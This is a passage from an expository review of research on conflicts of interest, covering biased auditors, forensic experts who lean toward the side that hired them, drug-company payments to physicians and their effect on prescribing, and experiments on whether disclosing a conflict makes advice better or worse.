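A sincere bias could have causes other than self-interest, though. Every agent read the client's own valuation first, and sellers' figures were far higher than buyers'. People tend to stay near a number they have just seen, even when they have no stake in it. This is probably not the whole explanation, because in the experiment on money the agents' role still mattered after Moore and colleagues adjusted statistically for the client's figure. Agents may also have merely stayed consistent with their public advice. Moore and colleagues reply to this objection that working professionals would feel this pressure even more strongly. That is plausible, but the bias would then come from having taken sides in public rather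 than from self-interest.

### Moral seduction

If an assigned role alone can bias judgment, a real auditor who keeps the same client for years might become much more biased. Moore and colleagues (2006) call this moral seduction, a gradual build-up of pressure to slant one's conclusions that most professionals don't notice. Their main example is the auditor described earlier, whose small concessions end in a cover-up. They predict that sudden, clear misconduct will be rare, because people find a large step harder to justify to themselves than a series of small ones.

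Part of the pressure on an auditor comes from the people she answers to. Expecting to justify a decision made people more careful in Tetlock's experiments, but it helps mainly when they don't know what their audience wants to hear. An auditor knows what her client wants, so she looks for reasons to agree before she decides and for reasons why she was right afterwards. If she later suspects that a decision was wrong, she can admit it and take a certain loss now, or keep quiet and risk a larger one later. People often gamble when every option is a loss, so she may keep quiet.

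Moore and colleagues also argue that the form of an audit makes bias easier, because the client proposes a figure and the auditor only has to approve it. Earlier research had found people more willing to endorse someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. In Moore and colleagues' own experiment on auditors, which tested a similar idea, some participants worked out their own figure before seeing the company's, and others judged the company's accounting first. The order made no significant difference, which weakens the argument for making auditors start from their own assessment.

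At hearings in 2000, the accounting firms pointed out that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. The theory that auditors are sincerely biased explains why regulators find so few incriminating memos, since auditors who believe their own judgments have nothing to confess. But the theory is hard to refute from case files, because a file without such memos fits both a sincerely biased auditor and an unbiased one. Testing it requires comparing many audits.

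### The reply from accounting scholars

In *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, Nelson (2006) replied that Moore and colleagues had paid too little attention to how the recent reforms changed the incentives of clients as well as auditors. An executive who faces prison for false accounts is less likely to ask an auditor to approve them, so a biased auditor would have fewer to approve. Nelson wanted more research before further reform. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect its profits.

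Auditors also have strong reasons to be accurate. The legal scholar A. C. Pritchard lists reputation, regulation and litigation as the incentives that promote good audits, and argues that potentially massive liability can undermine the other two. Andersen's collapse showed that a firm can lose everything. Moore and colleagues (2010) reply that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the pressures towards accuracy exactly balanced the pressures towards bias, especially since auditors face a client's displeasure immediately and a lawsuit only much later. This is a good reason to think that some bias remains, but it doesn't help us estimate how much.

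Researchers can look for that bias in real audits because companies disclose what they pay their auditors. If fees corrupt judgment, auditors who earn more from other services should produce worse audits. *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. Corrections were no more common among companies that bought financial information systems or internal audit services from their auditor, both of which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans. They were somewhat more common where the auditor sold unspecified other services, and less common where it sold tax services.

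Later studies did not settle the question. Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023), in *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality*, reviewed 124 publications and found no clear evidence that non-audit fees reduce the actual quality of audits, although the fees do reduce investors' confidence in audits. Of the 14 studies they list on whether auditors qualify their opinions, six found lower quality where non-audit fees were higher, six found no significant relation, one found higher quality and one had mixed results. Of 19 studies on warnings that a company might fail, four found lower quality and ten found no significant relation.

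Selling other services could improve an audit as well as bias it, because an auditor who has worked on a client's tax affairs understands the business better. The two effects might cancel out in the data. Audit quality is also hard to measure. An auditor who gives a clean opinion may be biased, or the accounts may be sound, and a company corrects its accounts only if someone finds the error. In *Conflicts of Interest in Accounting*, a 2005 commentary, Don Moore objects that accounting researchers had treated null results as evidence that fees don't matter, when small samples and poor measures could equally explain them.

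Even a convincing null result on fees would not refute most of the 1997 claim. The fee studies compare clients who pay their auditor a lot for other work with clients who pay less, but nearly all of these clients choose and pay their own auditor. The studies therefore test whether a larger stake adds to the bias, not whether auditors would judge differently if someone else hired them. The archival data and the laboratory results are compatible in that both leave the effect of extra money unclear, and only the laboratory results address whether an expert's judgment depends on which side they are on.

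Some evidence also suggests that a close relationship between auditor and manager can improve audits. In Van Elten's *Essays on Experimental Audit Research* (2018), 240 students played investors, managers and auditors over several rounds. Auditors who stayed with the same manager formed closer ties, but they also protected investors better and were more willing to reject a bad outcome. The benefit disappeared when auditors had little power over the manager. The students played for small stakes and did not risk losing a career-making client, but the result is a reason not to assume that rotating auditors must improve audits.

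### Forensic experts and the side that retains them

Courts offer a cleaner comparison because two sides can hire experts to judge the same person. In real trials, experts often favor the side that hired them, but this may be because lawyers choose experts who already agree with their side. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues ruled out this explanation in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by assigning experts to sides at random.

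Researchers recruited 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, trained them, and paid them to review case files of sexual offenders. The experts believed this was real consulting work. Each met a lawyer who appeared to represent either the prosecution or the defence, and then scored the same offenders with two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised relies on the expert's judgment of traits such as lack of remorse, while the Static-99R relies mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions.

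Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. They were trained professionals doing what they took to be their normal job. On the psychopathy checklist, the difference reached about 0.85 standard deviations in one case. On the Static-99R, which leaves less room for judgment, the largest difference was about half that. This pattern supports the idea that bias has more effect when scoring is more ambiguous.

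Like the experiment on auditors, this one had no neutral group, and the researchers didn't ask the experts for a private score or pay them for accuracy. Some experts may have skewed their scores on purpose, hoping the lawyer would hire them again. Murrie and colleagues concluded only that *some* experts showed the effect. Both sides paid the same, so the difference in scores came from which side hired the expert, but the experiment can't separate loyalty to that side from the hope of more work from it.

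### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

All of these experiments changed whom an expert served. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to undergo regular pollution audits by private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports the results of changing this arrangement itself.

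Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat fee, high enough to cover a proper audit, from a central fund. Independent technicians revisited a random sample of the plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

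Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

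This looks much more like deliberate bias than the laboratory results do. A chimney reading leaves little room for interpretation, and honest mistakes would not cluster just under the legal limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. Their answers changed with who chose them, who paid them and who might check their work, so the old system had not left them unable to measure pollution or given them a lasting false belief about how clean the plants were.

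The trial shows that the package as a whole led to the improvement, but not how much each change contributed. Random assignment and central payment removed the gain from pleasing a plant, repeat measurements raised the chance of getting caught, and no group of plants received one of these changes without the others. Comparing the two years would not isolate the effect of the accuracy bonus either, because by the second year auditors and plants had also had time to learn how the new system worked. A regulator that adopted only the central fund, without the repeat visits, would be relying on something the trial did not test. The trial also doesn't show that the same package would work as well for a goodwill valuation, where a second auditor can repeat the work but still has no correct reading to compare it with.

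## Physicians and payments from drug companies, 2000 to the present

Drug companies buy physicians lunches, hand out pens, cover travel to conferences and hire some physicians as speakers, but they rarely pay openly for a prescription. Around 2000, most physicians did not object to these gifts and payments. Wazana's review of 29 studies, *Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry* (2000), found that physicians met sales representatives about four times a month, a habit that began in medical school. Those who accepted travel money from a company tended to prescribe more of its drugs.

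In a survey by Steinman and colleagues, *Of principles and pens* (2001), most of the 105 residents thought they were immune to drug company promotions but their colleagues were not. They judged gifts more by price than by educational value. Thirteen considered free conference lunches inappropriate and eighteen objected to pens, yet all of them had accepted the gifts they objected to. In a later survey reported by I.M. Matters (2010), about 36% of physicians thought gifts or food affected their own prescribing, and 52% thought their colleagues were influenced.

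Dana describes a 1992 study in which drug companies paid for 20 physicians from one hospital to attend seminars on two drugs. Beforehand, all but one denied that the trip would influence them, but the hospital's use of both drugs rose afterwards, even relative to the national average. The pharmacy figures covered the whole hospital, so they don't show what each attendee prescribed.

One physician told Medical Economics that it was insulting to suggest she would prescribe a drug because of a trip or a dinner. Like Justice Scalia, she was responding only to the accusation of deliberate corruption.

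### Gifts with no conditions attached

In 2003 Dana and Loewenstein argued that gifts bias physicians without their noticing, much as a stake in the verdict biases bargainers. Part of the explanation is reciprocity, the feeling that a favour should be returned. Healthy Skepticism, a group critical of drug marketing, points out that the company chooses both the gift and the form of repayment, because the representative wants only support for the product in return. Repayment also costs the physician nothing, since, as Slate's *Why Do Drug Reps Give Doctors Free Pens?* (2017) notes, the patient or the insurer pays for the drug.

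A free lunch also gives the representative time to talk. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, put the cost of one more sales visit at roughly $213, of which only about $18 is the meal or other payment. In 81% of the cases they examined, a physician received payments for only one drug in a class of similar drugs, so most physicians who take payments hear mainly about one product. When a patient later needs a drug from that class, the physician may think of the promoted one first, which would bias her prescribing even if she felt no obligation.

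These explanations matter for rules that limit the value of gifts, because even a $15 lunch can get half an hour of a physician's attention. The US government once planned to investigate whether every drug company gift creates a conflict of interest. Katz (2003) reports in *All gifts large and small* that the health department's inspector general budgeted for a large study of drug marketing in 2002 and then dropped it. Meanwhile, the American Medical Association and the drug industry's trade group ran a joint educational campaign with contributions from nine large drug companies.

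### Residents reminded of their sacrifices

A physician who suspects that a gift is improper needs a way to feel comfortable taking it. Many say they deserve it after years of long hours, low pay and debt. In *Because I'm Worth It* (2010), Sah and Loewenstein tested whether this thought makes gifts seem more acceptable. They gave 301 US medical residents in paediatrics and family medicine what looked like a survey about quality of life and values.

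The control group answered the questions about gifts first. A second group first answered questions about their working hours, sleep, salary and debt. A third group answered those questions and then rated a suggested excuse, that stagnant salaries and rising debt justify accepting industry gifts.

| What residents answered before the questions about gifts | Residents | Found gifts acceptable | Average acceptability, from 1 to 5 |
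|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about sacrifices | 60 | 21.7% | 2.86 |
| Questions about their sacrifices | 120 | 47.5% | 3.13 |
| The same questions, then the suggested excuse | 121 | 60.3% | 3.44 |

The odds that a resident found gifts acceptable were about 3.3 times as high after the reminders as in the control group. The published odds ratio for this comparison is 1.81, the square root of 3.3, probably because of how the statistical model coded the groups.

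Most residents rejected the excuse, even though Sah and Loewenstein counted a neutral answer as agreement. Attitudes shifted most among the residents who rejected it. Those who accepted it found gifts fairly acceptable in all three groups, so their attitudes had less room to shift. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that the excuse may work without people noticing, since it influenced residents who said they disagreed with it. But residents may also have inferred from its wording, which began "Some physicians believe", that accepting gifts was normal in their profession.

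The survey measured what residents said was acceptable, but nobody offered them a gift or looked at their prescriptions. It helps explain how conscientious physicians come to accept a conflict of interest, but not how the conflict affects their treatment of patients. The residents' reasoning resembles moral licensing, except that the excuse is hardship rather than a good deed.

### Single meals and prescribing

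To study the prescriptions themselves, researchers needed to know which physicians had received which payments. Since August 2013, a US law known as the Sunshine Act has required drug and device companies to report their payments to physicians for a public database, Open Payments. This let researchers match payments to prescriptions under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for elderly and disabled people. According to I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020), 67% of US physicians received a payment between 2015 and 2017. The Hospitalist reports that payments totalled $12.1 billion over nearly a decade.

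Most of these payments are meals. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, matched the first five months of payments to the prescriptions of 279,669 physicians. For one heavily prescribed brand in each of four drug classes, they compared physicians who had received a single meal promoting that brand with physicians who had received none. The meals cost less than $20 on average.

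| Promoted drug | Used for | Share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio after one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | High cholesterol | 8.8% | 1.18 |
| Olmesartan | High blood pressure | 1.6% | 1.52 |
| Nebivolol | High blood pressure | 3.3% | 1.70 |
| Desvenlafaxine | Depression | 0.6% | 2.18 |

Physicians who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed still more of the promoted drug. The largest odds ratio, 2.18, was for desvenlafaxine, the least prescribed of the drugs, so the absolute difference is small. If desvenlafaxine made up 0.6% of antidepressant prescriptions by physicians who received no meal, that odds ratio would put its share at about 1.3% among those who received one.

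DeJong and colleagues call this an association, not cause and effect. One good reason for caution is that the meals took place between August and December 2013, but the prescriptions came from all of 2013, so physicians wrote many of them before the meals.

### Companies choose whom to pay

Drug companies track what physicians prescribe and send representatives to the ones who prescribe a lot. A physician may therefore get lunch because she already likes the drug. This selection problem can produce a strong association between payments and prescriptions even if no lunch changed a decision.

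*Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* reports that prescribers in Washington who took less than $500 in gifts in 2013 wrote prescriptions that cost an average of $114, against $85 for those who took none. The difference is hard to interpret because companies may have targeted prescribers who already favoured expensive drugs. The article acknowledges this possibility but argues that the gifts would still help to maintain the habit. That is possible, but the physicians might have kept the habit without any gifts.

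Carey and colleagues dealt with selection by following the same physicians over time. In an invented example, a physician treats 20 patients with a drug before her first company-paid lunch and 22 afterwards, while physicians who never take a payment go from 10 to 11. Comparing only the later figures would attribute 11 patients to the lunch. Her count rose by two and theirs by one, so comparing the changes attributes one patient to the lunch.

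They applied this method to 574 drugs, using Medicare records from 2013 to 2015. In the year after a first payment, the number of patients taking the promoted drug rose by about 1.8%, and spending on it rose by 7.6%. Spending rose more because the effect was concentrated in expensive drugs. Payments of $20 or less had nearly the same effect as payments in general. Physicians averaged 2.8 payments for the drug in that year, so these figures reflect the effect of more than one payment on average.

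The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the payments. Carey and colleagues found no sign of a difference in the twelve months before the first payment, which makes the assumption plausible. However, a representative might have timed her first visit for when a physician was about to see more suitable patients.

The number of patients taking the drug stayed higher for about nine months and then returned to its earlier level. A fading memory of the sales pitch, or a fading sense of obligation, seems more likely to explain this than a lasting false belief about the drug, which should have kept the number high for longer. A bias that lasted only for the moment doesn't fit well either, because physicians had usually finished their lunch long before they saw the patient.

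In *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, Agha and Zeltzer (2019) used a similar method to study three new blood thinners. Physicians who took payments were already increasing their prescribing of these drugs each quarter before the first payment, so Agha and Zeltzer subtracted that trend. After this correction, each quarter with a meal raised a physician's prescribing of the drug by about 5%, and each quarter with a speaking or consulting payment by about 6%.

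The two percentages are surprisingly close, given that the median meal cost $13 and the median speaking or consulting payment was more than $2,000. But the paid speakers and consultants already prescribed about five times as much as the physicians who received meals, so their 6% increase meant 0.37 extra patients a quarter in the Medicare sample, against 0.06 for a meal. They also had more reason to please the company, because they received an average of $38,261 over three years for each drug and could expect more if the relationship continued. A $13 meal gives a physician no such reason, so a deliberate trade is unlikely to explain the effect of meals.

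Agha and Zeltzer also looked at colleagues who shared patients with a paid speaker or consultant. The company had not selected these colleagues to be paid, which reduces the selection problem. Each of them prescribed about 2% more of the drug after the payment, and because a paid physician had more than 60 such colleagues on average, their combined increase was larger than hers. The effect was stronger among those who shared more patients with her. They may have seen her prescriptions and taken them as a specialist's honest opinion of the drug. If so, one expert's conflict of interest can bias the judgment of colleagues who have no conflict themselves.

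How much of the raw association the payments caused is harder to determine. Carey and colleagues report that physicians who would later take a payment already prescribed $460 a month more, whereas the payments raised spending by about $18 a month. On those figures, the payments would account for only about 4% of the gap in a raw comparison. But Carey and colleagues also describe the $460 as a 9% difference, and a 9% initial difference followed by a 7.6% rise would make the payments responsible for nearly half of the gap. The dollar figures and the percentages don't seem to have the same base, since average spending on a drug was only about $230 a month.

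DeJong and colleagues' odds ratios are also much larger than a rise of 2% to 6%, though they concern other drugs and compare different things. Most of the raw association probably reflects whom companies choose to pay. The remaining effect is small for each physician but profitable for the company. Carey and colleagues estimate that about $600 of visits and meals brings in about $3,000 of extra sales within a year.

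These small estimates may understate the effect of a long relationship. Grennan and colleagues compared cardiologists at hospitals with and without bans on sales visits, and estimated that meals raised prescribing of the promoted cholesterol drug by roughly 70%. Agha and Zeltzer think this figure is much larger because it measures the effect of the whole relationship between a company and a physician, whereas following the same physician measures what each new payment adds. Hospitals that ban sales visits may also differ in other ways, such as a stronger commitment to cheap generic drugs.

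### Limits on sales visits

A before-and-after comparison of hospitals avoids some of these problems. In *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017) followed physicians at 19 US academic medical centres that restricted sales visits, which the industry calls detailing, between 2006 and 2012. They compared these physicians with a control group.

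Psychiatric News (2017) reports that after the restrictions, the promoted drugs' share of prescriptions in their class fell by an average of 1.67 percentage points relative to the control group, while the share of drugs without sales visits rose by 0.84 points. A promoted drug with 20% of the prescriptions in its class would have dropped to about 18.3%. Market shares changed significantly in six of the eight drug classes.

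The restrictions applied to physicians whether or not they already liked a company's drug, so the result is hard to explain by companies targeting the physicians who did. But the centres chose to adopt the rules, and may have encouraged cheaper prescribing in other ways at the same time. Many also banned gifts, so the study can't separate the effect of free lunches from the effect of sales conversations.

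Aaron Mitchell and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of payments and prescribing in the Annals of Internal Medicine. According to Physician's Weekly (2020), 30 of the studies found a positive association in every analysis, six had mixed results, and none found only null results. They concluded that the link was probably causal, partly because 25 studies found that larger or more frequent payments went with more prescribing. But that pattern would also appear if companies spent the most on doctors who already favored their drugs. Nine studies found that prescribing rose after the payment, which is better evidence that payments affect prescribing. Mitchell and colleagues judged 21 of the 36 studies to have a serious risk of bias, and researchers may have left some null results unpublished.

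### Whether payments inform physicians

Even if payments increase prescribing, patients may benefit. Defenders of sales visits say representatives keep busy physicians up to date on new drugs. Agha and Zeltzer cite research on atrial fibrillation, a common heart-rhythm disorder, in which only about half of the patients who should have received a blood thinner under the guidelines got one. A representative who reminded physicians of the guidelines could prevent strokes.

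Agha and Zeltzer examined which patients received the extra prescriptions. Blood thinners can cause dangerous bleeding, so better-informed physicians should prescribe fewer of them to patients at high risk of it, but each quarter with a meal raised prescribing by 1.7% among both high-risk and low-risk patients. Agha and Zeltzer also found no improvement on a second guideline, which covers how much a patient stands to gain from the drug. Some of the extra patients may still have needed treatment, but the physicians did not get better at choosing whom to treat.

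Carey and colleagues looked for harm in two other ways and found none. When five major drugs lost their patents, physicians who had taken payments for the brand moved their patients to the cheaper generic as quickly as other physicians. This is a weak test of loyalty, because companies had cut most of their payments for these drugs before the generics arrived, and pharmacists in many states substitute generics automatically. Carey and colleagues also compared how well drugs work within three classes, for example by how much each statin lowers cholesterol. Payments did not lead physicians to choose noticeably less or more effective drugs. This comparison uses one average figure for each drug, so it can't show whether a particular patient needed the drug or could have done as well on a cheaper one.

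Newer evidence on cancer drugs includes data on patients' survival. When physicians receive a payment related to a cancer drug that they administer themselves, they prescribe about 4% more of it under Medicare over the next twelve months. The increase begins in the month of the payment and fades within a year, much as Carey and colleagues found for other drugs. The physicians also start treating patients whose risk of death was already lower. Spending on cancer drugs rises, but patients' mortality doesn't improve. The drugs might still relieve some symptoms, which mortality figures don't measure, but they can also have serious side effects.

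## Why disclosing a conflict can make advice worse, 2003 to 2020

After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, US regulators banned some conflicts of interest and required disclosure of many others. Disclosure means telling people who rely on an expert's judgment about the expert's conflict of interest. It cost little and disrupted nobody's business. It also seemed fair, because people could decide for themselves how far to trust the expert. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites Philip Hart, a US senator who argued in 1975 that disclosure was a sufficient response to conflicts of interest in politics, since voters could judge whether a conflict had influenced an official.

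Supporters of disclosure hoped that clients would discount advice from someone with a stake in it, and that experts who wanted to be believed would avoid conflicts. But discounting is hard for the client. When a physician mentions that a drug company pays her, her patient has to guess whether the payment has made her slightly or much too keen on the drug. He also has to assume that her advice would have been the same if she had not disclosed the payment.

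### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested that last assumption in an article with the same title as the dissertation. They assigned 147 undergraduates to be advisers or clients. Clients estimated the value of the coins in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06 each. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Clients didn't know the range and saw the jar for only about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Before seeing it, each client received a written suggestion from an anonymous adviser.

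A client earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse estimate, and nothing for an error of more than $5. Some advisers earned money on the same scale for their client's accuracy. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the client overestimated the jar's value, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. For about half of these advisers, the experimenters disclosed in large type under the advice that the adviser's pay depended on how high the client's estimate was. All the advisers also privately wrote down their own best estimate and could earn up to $2 if it was accurate.

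The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Cain gives these results, averaged over the six jars:

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Client's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
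| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised advisers' figures by $4 and increased clients' errors, and both effects were statistically significant. Clients also earned less and advisers earned more, the opposite of what disclosure is meant to do, but these changes narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = .052 for clients and .07 for advisers).

Clients who learned of the conflict gave an average estimate of $18.14, almost exactly the true average, but they earned less because their estimates were more scattered. A client who guesses $7 too high on one jar and $7 too low on the next is right on average but earns nothing for either. People also tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice sometimes moved a client closer to the truth. To correct for this, Cain and colleagues recalculated the earnings as if each jar had been worth what the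 unconflicted advisers thought it was worth. On that measure, disclosure cut clients' earnings from $1.89 to $1.42, a statistically significant loss.

The private estimates show that most of the exaggeration was deliberate. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict gave advice $3.32 above their private estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict went $7.10 above theirs. The two groups' private estimates hardly differed, so disclosure made these advisers more willing to mislead without noticeably changing what they believed.

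### House prices and a replication

The clients may have had too little information to protect themselves, and the advisers may have had no reputation to lose, because they were anonymous and their advice went to a random client in each round. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) made the task more realistic in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* by using four houses near their campus in Pittsburgh, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Clients got a photograph, a map and details such as the number of bedrooms. Advisers also saw the tax valuation and recent sale prices of similar houses. Each client kept the same adviser for all four houses, and from the third house onwards both learned the previous house's real price. Advisers who had to disclose their conflict copied out a sentence by hand stating that they earned more if the client's estimate was high.

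The version in Cain's dissertation had 261 participants:

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $202,978 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Advice | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Client's estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Client's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

This time, clients who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $25,600 on average, significantly more than the $11,200 when they did not know. This was not enough to offset the worse advice. Their earnings fell by more than a third, although the rise in their average estimate was not statistically significant.

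An invented example shows how disclosure can leave a client worse off even though it makes her more sceptical. Suppose a house is worth $200,000. An adviser with a hidden conflict suggests $230,000, and the client takes off $10,000 out of ordinary caution, so she overvalues the house by $20,000. If the adviser has to disclose the conflict, he suggests $250,000. The client now takes off $20,000 and arrives at $230,000, so she overvalues the house by $30,000. Her error grows because disclosure raised the advice by $20,000 but her discount by only $10,000.

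In 2019 Sunita Sah repeated Cain and colleagues' house-price experiment and again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure. She found little or no sign that clients gave higher estimates, became less accurate or discounted the advice more. But when she combined her results with the original results, clients earned less with disclosure. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the harm to clients.

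### Why advisers exaggerate more

An adviser who expects the client to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate, which Cain and colleagues call strategic exaggeration. Disclosure may also relieve the adviser's conscience, because the client has been warned. They call this moral licensing, a term that usually means behaving worse after doing something that seems to show one's good character, in this case giving an honest warning.

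Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, admit that strategic exaggeration doesn't make much sense for a purely selfish adviser. If a higher figure would earn him more, he should give it whether or not he discloses the conflict. Something must hold him back when he doesn't disclose, perhaps guilt or the fear that the client would stop believing him.

Two follow-up experiments in the 2011 article tested the explanations separately. In the first, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less, expecting a suspicious client to dismiss an extreme figure. In the second, people judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict. This supports moral licensing, but the experiment measured what people find acceptable, which might not affect how they advise.

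*Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts* reports another experiment, in which deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. Advisers did not expect clients to react much to disclosure, and they did not find deception any more acceptable after it.

### Why clients don't protect themselves

Even an explicit warning may not stop people from using a number they have just seen. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low, and others learned that it was random. Accurate answers improved their chances of winning $100. The students' answers still followed the figure, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

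Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, describes an experiment in which 120 members of the public in Pittsburgh chose between two lotteries decided by the roll of a die. Lottery A offered clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in an earlier test preferred it. Each person received a recommendation from a stranger, then chose while the stranger watched. Most of the strangers had a conflict of interest, because they got a prize only if the person they advised chose lottery B.

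The share of people who chose the worse lottery rose from 42% when the adviser kept quiet about the conflict of interest to 76% when the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made advisers slightly more likely to recommend the worse lottery, but not by enough to explain this increase. Among people who received that recommendation, the share who followed it rose from 53% to 81%, even though they could see all the prizes and trusted the advice less after disclosure. They also reported more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about turning the advice down.

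Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. Once both people know what the adviser stands to gain, the disclosure can feel like a request for a favour, and refusing can feel like walking past a beggar who has asked for money. In another study, summarised by Loewenstein and colleagues, people playing patients listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. When the doctor disclosed that he would profit from it, they trusted him less but felt more uncomfortable about refusing, because refusing might imply that he was corrupt.

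Real patients might resist this pressure better, because agreeing to unnecessary surgery is a bigger sacrifice than giving up a chance at a $20 voucher to please a stranger. But the pressure might also be stronger for them, since a patient may have known her doctor for years and need his help again.

### Experiments in which disclosure helped

The coin-jar advisers faced no punishment for bad advice, and their clients could not walk away. Church and Kuang changed both conditions in an experiment that paired 202 students as advisers and investors. The investor estimated the value of a risky asset and decided how much of a small sum to put into it. The adviser earned more if the investor's estimate was higher, but only if the investor put something in. In some sessions the investor could also commit to paying 10 points ($1) to fine the adviser 25 points if the investment lost money and the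 advice had been too far from the true value.

The advisers' average bias was 20 points without disclosure, whether or not investors could impose the penalty. It was 15 points with disclosure alone and 10 when investors could also impose the penalty. Disclosure alone made no statistically significant difference, so it did not backfire. Without the penalty, 22% of investors who knew about the conflict protected themselves by investing nothing, while everyone who didn't know invested. Only 15% of investors who knew about the conflict used the penalty when it was available, so most of its effect seems to have come from the threat.

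Evidence is mixed on whether reputation keeps disclosure from making advice worse. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the finding that disclosure can increase bias, but the effect shrank or even reversed as participants gained experience and advisers built reputations. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by contrast, advisers whom clients could choose by reputation showed little bias until disclosure was introduced, and then they gave self-serving advice. Perhaps advisers who have admitted a conflict have less of a reputation for impartiality to protect.

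Disclosure helped much more clearly when advisers could refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2013), advisers learned exactly how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in. Their clients saw only nine squares of the grid and earned $5 for an estimate within ten dots of the truth. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the client's estimate was too high. In the second, advisers could choose between that kind of pay and a scheme that rewarded them when the client was accurate.

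| | Adviser could not refuse: undisclosed | Adviser could not refuse: disclosed | Adviser could refuse: undisclosed | Adviser could refuse: disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement in the advice (dots) | 29 | 92 | 62 | 8 |
| Clients within ten dots of the truth | 27.5% | 13% | 14% | 35% |
| Client's average earnings | $1.37 | $0.65 | $0.71 | $1.73 |

When advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, 63% did so if it would stay hidden, but only 33% did if they would have to disclose it. Those who refused earned an average of $1.79, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted, and most gave ethical reasons for refusing. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted a hidden conflict, 16% accepted one they had to disclose, and 23% accepted when they could choose whether to disclose. Clients in the voluntary group learned if their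 adviser had declined to disclose, so silence looked suspicious. Voluntary disclosure would probably work less well where clients don't notice that anything is missing.

The effect of disclosure may also depend on professional norms. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, argues that disclosure reminds advisers of what people in their position are supposed to do. Among ordinary participants, disclosure tended to increase bias when they played financial advisers, whom people expect to be self-interested, and to reduce it when they played doctors. Among real financial and medical advisers, whose professional norms often put clients first, disclosure typically reduced bias. If Sah is right, the coin-jar results may be a poor guide to how trained professionals behave, since no professional norms apply to estimating the value of coins.

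### Whether the lies were too obvious

Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that most of these favourable results come from experiments that made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. Koch and Schmidt told advisers a very narrow range for the true value and then gave clients feedback, so clients could often see that the last piece of advice had been false. Church and Kuang's system automatically identified and fined bad advice once an investor had asked for the penalty. In some of Sah's experiments, the advisers playing doctors knew that one option was clearly better for the client, while those playing financial advisers could plausibly defend the worse one. That makes it hard to tell whether medical norms or the lack of an excuse reduced the bias.

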